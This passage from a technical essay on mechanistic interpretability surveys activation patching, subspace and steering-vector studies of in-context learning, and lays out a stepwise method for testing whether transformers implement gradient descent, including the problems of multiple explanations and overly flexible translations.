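Other researchers replace only part of an activation. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions and asked for the matching word, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". They tested several Llama and Qwen2.5 models, and their main results come from the 80-layer Llama-3.1 70B. They extracted a subspace from the last token's activations for many descriptions, and the structure of this subspace stays nearly the same from the middle layers to the late ones.

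They then corrupted the prompt and restored only the part of the activation inside this subspace. With 24 examples, this recovered about 91% of the lost log-probability of the right word when they had corrupted the descriptions in the examples, and 88% when they had corrupted the words. When they had corrupted the query, it recovered 98%. Random subspaces of the same size recovered much less. Deleting the subspace at the most sensitive layers lowered the log-probability of the right word by just over 1, which cut its probability to about a third, so the model has other ways to reach the answer.

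This is strong causal evidence for where the information is located and for some of what it represents, but it probably doesn't represent the task. Xu and colleagues built the subspace from differences between queries, so it should mainly encode which concept the model is about to name. One of their experiments supports this: they measured the shift from one concept to another under one set of examples, rotated it, and used it to change the model's answer under a different set.

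A model can also represent a task without acting on it. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how the residual stream changed when they replaced one rule in the prompt with another, then added this difference to a run with the wrong rule. This restored the original behaviour in 94 to 100% of cases in three models, while differences from mismatched rules did so in 5 to 31%. In ordinary runs, however, a rule could be present in the activations without determining the response, because the attention contributions from its tokens were too weak at the words where the choice was made.

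### An error signal in verb choice

English speakers can say "gave the child the ball" or "gave the ball to the child". Verbs favour one form or the other to varying degrees, which is called verb bias. After reading sentences in one form, people and language models become more likely to use that form, an effect called priming. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, used priming to study graded quantities in Llama models.

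They extracted vectors at the verb from prompts with several sentences in the same form, then added them to new sentences without those examples. In Llama-2-13B, vectors from layer 15 onwards shifted the model's preference towards the form in the prompt for all 22 verbs tested. The researchers then found a direction in these vectors that predicted verb bias and edited the vectors along it. When they changed each bias $b$ to $1 - b$, the relation between a verb's original bias and the model's preference reversed. When they set all the biases to the same value, the differences between verbs disappeared. The vectors therefore contain a quantity that affects the model's choice by degrees.

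The same set-up allows a more direct test of gradient descent, in which larger errors cause larger updates. Let $b$ be the probability of the "to" form for a verb, and let $s$ be 1 if the prompt uses that form. If the prompt uses the "to" form, the error is 0.1 for a verb with $b = 0.9$ and 0.8 for a verb with $b = 0.2$. A gradient step on the squared error with learning rate $\eta$ moves the preference by $\eta(s - b)$, so the update should be eight times as large for the second verb. Zhou and colleagues had already found that surprising sentences cause more priming in language models.

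The inserted vectors did not reproduce this. They shifted preferences more towards the "to" form when they came from verbs that already favoured it. Zhou and colleagues did find a direction that predicted the error, and editing it changed preferences as an error-driven account predicts. However, they caution that this direction largely reflects which form the prompt used.

This counts against the idea that the vector at the verb contains the result of a gradient step. The full model might still take such a step, since the relevant signal could be at a later token. Zhou and colleagues suggest that low-rank weight updates might describe the missing part better, but such a description exists for any prompt, by the identity of Dherin and colleagues.

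Even the effect in ordinary prompts would not single out gradient descent. Consider a Bayesian whose initial belief about the verb is worth $n$ observations. After one new sentence, the estimate moves by

$$\frac{s - b}{n + 1}$$

which is the gradient step with $\eta = 1/(n+1)$.

### What the interventions imply about the known procedures

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, derive a prediction about activations from regression. They assume that the regression weights $w$ vary between tasks in only a few directions. Ridge regression then mainly has to estimate a few coordinates, and with a suitable penalty its estimate of them is also the Bayesian posterior mean. If a language model does something similar, the information about the task should lie in a small subspace of its activations.

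In Llama-3-8B, Tang and colleagues found a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions in the 4,096-dimensional residual stream for prompts about factual relations. Restoring the activations in this subspace after corrupting the prompt recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while restoring all the other dimensions recovered none. Inserting the subspace component for another relation redirected the model's answers to that relation. These results confirmed the prediction, but the prediction isn't specific to regression. Any procedure that identifies the relation and stores the result compactly would pass the same test, including a lookup among relations known from pretraining. Tang and colleagues say their analysis doesn't prove how a transformer learns in context.

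Wang and colleagues found a preference for unambiguous examples, which also fits both Bayesian inference and gradient descent. A Bayesian learner deciding between capitalising and copying gets no evidence from "B → B", because it is equally likely under both. A gradient learner that starts by copying makes no error on that example, so it doesn't update. Both learners would rely on "c → C".

Addition is a better task for separating the accounts, because Hu and colleagues know how the model encodes $k$. One gradient step on half the squared error, starting from $k = 0$, gives $\eta\sum_i (y_i - x_i)$, and least squares gives the average of $y_i - x_i$. The heads similarly add up a signal for each $y_i - x_i$, but these signals are vectors that encode numbers with periodic functions, and the sum of the vectors for two numbers need not resemble the vector for their average.

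Suppose one example adds 2 and another adds 8. Least squares gives $k = 5$. As a simplification, let the vectors consist only of waves with periods 2, 5 and 10, all equally strong. The match between the vectors for two numbers that differ by $d$ is then

$$\cos\frac{2\pi d}{2} + \cos\frac{2\pi d}{5} + \cos\frac{2\pi d}{10}$$

The match between the vectors for two numbers is 3 if the numbers are identical, 0.5 if they differ by 6 and −2.12 if they differ by 3. The sum of the vectors for 2 and 8 therefore has a match of 3.5 with each of them and −4.24 with 5. Including slow waves of the same strength doesn't change the order of these matches. If later layers select the number with the closest match, the model should add 2 or 8, not 5.

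The heads would then be doing something closer to counting votes than to taking a gradient step on $k$. A Bayesian who allows for faulty examples would also divide the probability between 2 and 8. But a Bayesian would become more certain with each example that agrees, whereas attention weights sum to one, so five such examples should give roughly the same vector as one. Hu and colleagues used prompts with conflicting examples to read the signals inside the model. The model's answers to these prompts would also help to separate the accounts, because for a query of 20, least squares predicts 25, while the voting account predicts 22 or 28.

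## How to test a proposed mechanism and what the tests leave undecided

The two accounts of addition are testable because each predicts particular answers. The claim that successive layers run gradient descent can do the same. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the usual form of this claim, in which each layer performs one step, so a transformer with $L$ layers approximates $L$ steps. For the points $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$ and a step size of 0.1, a three-layer network would update $w$ to 0.8, then 1.2, then 1.4, and answer 4.2 for a query of 3. A researcher can check in six steps whether a trained network does this.

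### Step one: say where $w$ is

The researcher has to identify the activations that hold $w$ after each layer. This is hard because a network can run gradient descent without storing $w$ anywhere. In the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, each layer updates the labels instead. When $w$ is 1.2, the positions of the two examples hold the remaining errors, 0.8 and 0.6, and the query's position holds the current prediction, 3.6. To set $w$ to 0.8, the researcher must change these three numbers to 1.2, 1.4 and 2.4.

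*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) uses a different task, in which the transformer has to output $w$ itself. It keeps $w$ separate from the examples, so changing one vector is enough. Someone who looked only for such a vector could wrongly conclude that a network built like von Oswald's doesn't run gradient descent.

### Step two: find inputs on which the rivals disagree

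On the original points, ridge regression with a penalty of 5/7 also answers 4.2. Closed-form least squares answers 4.8, and it is a serious rival too, since Hagiwara found a small trained network that mainly computes it. Halving both the inputs and the labels separates all three:

| Answer for a query of 3 | Original points | Inputs and labels halved |
|---|---|---|
| Three gradient steps | 4.2 | 1.58 |
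| Ridge regression, penalty 5/7 | 4.2 | 3.05 |
| Closed-form least squares | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Halving the points is a gentler test than tripling them, because very large inputs may make a network fail for reasons unrelated to its algorithm. The halved points are still ordinary and lie near a line with the same slope.

A network that runs three steps of gradient descent and one that evaluates the formula for the third step, $w_3$, directly give the same outputs for every input. Researchers sometimes use the size of the network to decide between such mechanisms. Hagiwara argues against four gradient steps in a two-layer network because an earlier construction needed three layers for two steps. This argument is reasonable, but training may find a more compact construction than people have thought of so far.

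### Step three: change $w$ and predict the answer

The researcher now runs the network on the original points, stops after the second layer, where $w$ should be 1.2, and sets $w$ to 0.8. The one remaining gradient step takes $w$ from 0.8 to 1.2, so the answer should fall from 4.2 to 3.6.

It is better to try several values than one. If the last layer takes a gradient step, the answer should be $3(0.5w + 0.8)$, or $1.5w + 2.4$, for any $w$ the researcher inserts. Other accounts predict different lines:

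| What the network does with the value after layer two | Normal answer | Answer with $w$ set to 0.8 | Change in answer per unit of $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one more gradient step from it | 4.2 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Uses it unchanged | 3.6 | 2.4 | 3 |
| Ignores it and uses the formula for $w_3$ | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Ignores it and solves in closed form | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0 |

In the last two rows, a probe might still decode 1.2 from the activations. Darade and Thorat similarly used probes to decode quotients that had no effect on the answer through the route they tested.

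A partial change can be misleading. In von Oswald's construction, suppose the researcher changes the two errors to 1.2 and 1.4 but forgets to change the prediction so far from 3.6. The last layer adds $0.1 \times (3 \times 1.2 + 6 \times 1.4) = 1.2$, and the network answers 4.8. This happens to be the closed-form answer, even though the network took a gradient step to reach it.

The change to $w$ should also come after a late layer, because each step of gradient descent on these points halves the effect of a wrong $w$. In a ten-layer network, setting $w$ to 0.8 after the second layer would change the final answer by only 0.005. A closed-form network's answer would not change, so the test could hardly distinguish the two networks.

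### Step four: add controls

A change in the network's answer after an intervention is weak evidence for a proposed mechanism, because most large interventions change the answer. If random vectors of the same length as the tested vector typically shift the answer by 0.5, a fall of 0.6 from the tested vector means little. Removing attention heads should likewise be compared with removing the same number of random heads, preferably from the same layers. An untrained network, which Deutch and colleagues used as a baseline for similarity scores, shows how much of an effect comes from the architecture or the researcher's method.

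A further control copies the activations for $w$ from a prompt that has different labels but should produce the same $w$. The points $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 3.5)$ give the same $\sum x_i y_i$ and $\sum x_i^2$ as the original points, so gradient descent passes through the same values of $w$. Copying the activations should therefore leave the answer at 4.2. If the answer changes, the activations carry something besides $w$ that affects it.

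### Step five: measure what the parts leave out

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes two criteria for judging whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Removing the parts that are important according to the explanation should do substantial damage (comprehensiveness), and removing the other parts should do little (sufficiency).

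An explanation can do much better on one test than on the other. The three heads that Hu and colleagues found for addition supplied nearly all the information the model needed about the number to add, yet the model kept about half its usual accuracy without their normal outputs. A researcher should report both figures and the prompts on which the explanation fails, since a good average can hide a type of prompt that the explanation doesn't cover at all.

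### Step six: repeat it elsewhere

A result from one network may depend on its random starting weights. In each of Hagiwara's two studies, the proposed way of dividing appeared clearly in only two of ten networks. Results may also depend on the task and the size of the model, so it matters to repeat the test on other tasks and larger models. Liu and colleagues consider it unclear whether findings about learning algorithms in simplified settings apply to standard transformers trained end to end. Standard transformers use softmax, read only earlier positions, and contain feedforward layers and normalisation, any of which could change what training produces.

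### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation of the same network can pass tests of this kind. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1, but not both. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

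They ran every possible circuit in the network on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to assign each neuron in a circuit a logic gate that fitted its activations, and found an average of 536 per circuit. They also worked in reverse, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate values. Both algorithms scored perfectly on the swap test, with 159 successful mappings in all.

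Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that began with algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, but only up to about four gates. Preferring the simplest explanation also left more than one.

I expect the problem to be much milder for regression. For XOR, a neuron only has to sort four input combinations into two groups, so accidental matches are easy to find. A false account of the regression network would have to predict a different number for every $w$ and every set of points. But Méloux and colleagues are right that anyone who thinks the problem goes away in realistic models has to show why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished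 handwritten zeros from ones.

### Translations that do the network's work

The swap test also depends on how freely researchers may translate activations into an algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that with no restrictions on the translation, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The two most important assumptions of the proof are that different inputs always produce different hidden states, and that each possible output can be reached from some hidden state in every layer. The remaining assumptions are that the set of inputs is countable, and that the network solves the task and has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

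In the regression example, a network can pass the test for gradient descent without performing it if the translation performs it instead. Suppose the network evaluates the formula for $w_3$ directly. Its hidden state identifies the prompt, so the translation can recover the two points and calculate $w = 1.2$ from them. When the researcher sets $w$ to 0.8, the translation finds a hidden state from which the network will output 3.6.

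Sutter and colleagues also found such translations in practice. They gave Pythia language models sentences such as one in which Kristi and Juana find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the one that has appeared only once. With flexible nonlinear translations, it scored perfectly even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear translations, it scored nearly perfectly only on the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

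Restricting translations to linear maps helps, but it doesn't entirely solve the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented a grammatical rule that no competent model follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the woman are"). Suppose a model has one direction that distinguishes masculine from feminine subjects and an unrelated one that makes plural verbs more likely. A linear map can combine the two, so that changing the gender from masculine to feminine also makes a plural verb more likely. The researchers found such a map for Pythia-1b, so the model appeared to follow the invented rule.

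A case in Llama-3.1-8B is more worrying because it involves a rule that people might expect a model to use, carrying a one when adding. Adding 27 and 64 requires a carry, so copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found a linear map with which such swaps worked. But when they deleted the two dimensions that the map used, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% normally and 99.12% on average after deleting two random dimensions. Those dimensions were evidently mostly unnecessary for adding, although other parts of the model might have compensated for their loss.

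The researchers also moved activations to many points in these two dimensions and recorded the answers. Ordinary prompts with and without a carry formed separate clusters, but moving a prompt's activations to either cluster left its answer unchanged. The answer changed only when the activations moved in the perpendicular direction, along which ordinary prompts didn't differ. For a real grammatical feature, whether the subject is singular or plural, each cluster lay in the region that produced the matching verb.

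The same check would work in the regression network. In ordinary runs, prompts with different values of $w$ should differ along the direction the researcher uses to change the answer from 4.2 to 3.6.

### What ablation and patching do to a model

Removing a component can put a model into a state it never normally enters. Suppose a head's output ranges from 9 to 11, and the next layer subtracts 10 to recover a small signal between −1 and 1. Setting the output to zero leaves the next layer with −10, which could make the answer wrong even if the signal didn't matter. Kadem and Zheng note that replacing the output with its average reduces this risk. But this doesn't always help. If the output is 0 on half of the prompts and 10 on the rest, the average is 5, which the head never outputs.

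Patching has the same weakness. The forgotten prediction in step three left the model with errors from $w = 0.8$ and a prediction from $w = 1.2$, a combination no ordinary prompt would produce. Makelov and colleagues (2024) warned that patching part of an activation can work by switching on a pathway that is dormant in normal use. Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that this need not make an explanation unfaithful. According to Méloux and colleagues, they argued in part that such an explanation still lets researchers predict and control the model. That seems right if the goal is only control, but it doesn't help researchers find out what the model does without intervention.

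Redundant components cause the opposite error by making a real mechanism appear unimportant. If two attention heads do the same job, removing either may do little harm even though removing both does a lot. Kadem and Zheng point out that the usual criteria assume the effect of removing one component doesn't depend on whether another is present, but in transformers it often does.

Replacing a head's output with a specific wrong value can reveal a second copy that removing the output would miss. Suppose two heads both supply $w$ and the last layer averages them. Setting one of them to 0.8 gives an average of 1.0 and an answer of 3.9, halfway between the original 4.2 and the 3.6 predicted by a researcher who knew of only one head. The researcher would then know that about half of the effect was missing and could look for the second head.

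### Restrictions, predictions and equivalent accounts

Geiger and colleagues accept the proof that unrestricted translations can fit any algorithm to a network. They grant that the network then implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the translation gives a researcher control over the network. But they think some such claims explain little. Researchers usually want to know what a model will do on inputs they haven't tried, and a translation that doesn't reflect how the network works is unlikely to help. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle variants of a task, such as prices in a different currency.

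Sutter and colleagues' flexible translations failed on sentences with new names, so researchers should fit the translation on one set of prompts, freeze it, and write down their predictions for a different set. For the halved points, the last gradient step gives an answer of $2.625w + 0.6$, so setting $w$ to 0.8 should produce 2.7.

Testing on new inputs of the same kind may not expose a parasite feature, since the gender rule also worked on sentences that the researchers had held back. The new inputs should change the size of the predicted effect. For example, lowering $w$ from 1.2 to 0.8 should reduce the answer by 0.6 on the original points and by 1.05 on the halved ones. A map that lowered the answer by a fixed amount would match at most one of these reductions.

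Some of the remaining explanations may not actually conflict. Méloux and colleagues compare them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different things but make the same predictions. In the two-point example, one account could be that the network updates $w$ and another that it reduces the errors. Errors of 0.8 and 0.6 imply $w = 1.2$, and $w = 1.2$ implies those errors, so the two accounts make the same predictions about any change that amounts to a new $w$. Their predictions differ only if someone changes one error alone, because no value of $w$ then fits both errors.

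### How much detail is enough

Whether that difference matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to predict the network's answers can use either account, but someone who wants to edit the network has to know which activations to change. Barez and colleagues likewise distinguish a pragmatic approach to interpretability, which aims at useful interventions, from an ambitious one, which seeks complete understanding. They also say the field's standards are still evolving and point to recent calls for claims to be falsifiable and reproducible.

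Algorithms can be described at several levels of detail. Geiger and colleagues give the example of stochastic gradient descent, which covers many methods. One of these, Adam, has a particular update rule, and a working version of Adam also needs a learning rate. Similarly, knowing that a network improves an estimate layer by layer is enough to suggest that extra layers should help. If we also know that the method is plain gradient descent, we can expect slow progress when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. To predict that the two-point network will break down once the inputs more than double, we also need to know that the step size is 0.1.

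Adding detail makes an account more accurate for one network but often less useful for others. A complete list of a network's weights would reproduce all of its answers, including any small departures from gradient descent, but wouldn't help predict the answers of a second network trained from a different random start. The description "gradient steps of about 0.1" might predict both networks' answers to within a few hundredths, and it would be more useful for explaining why the two behave alike.
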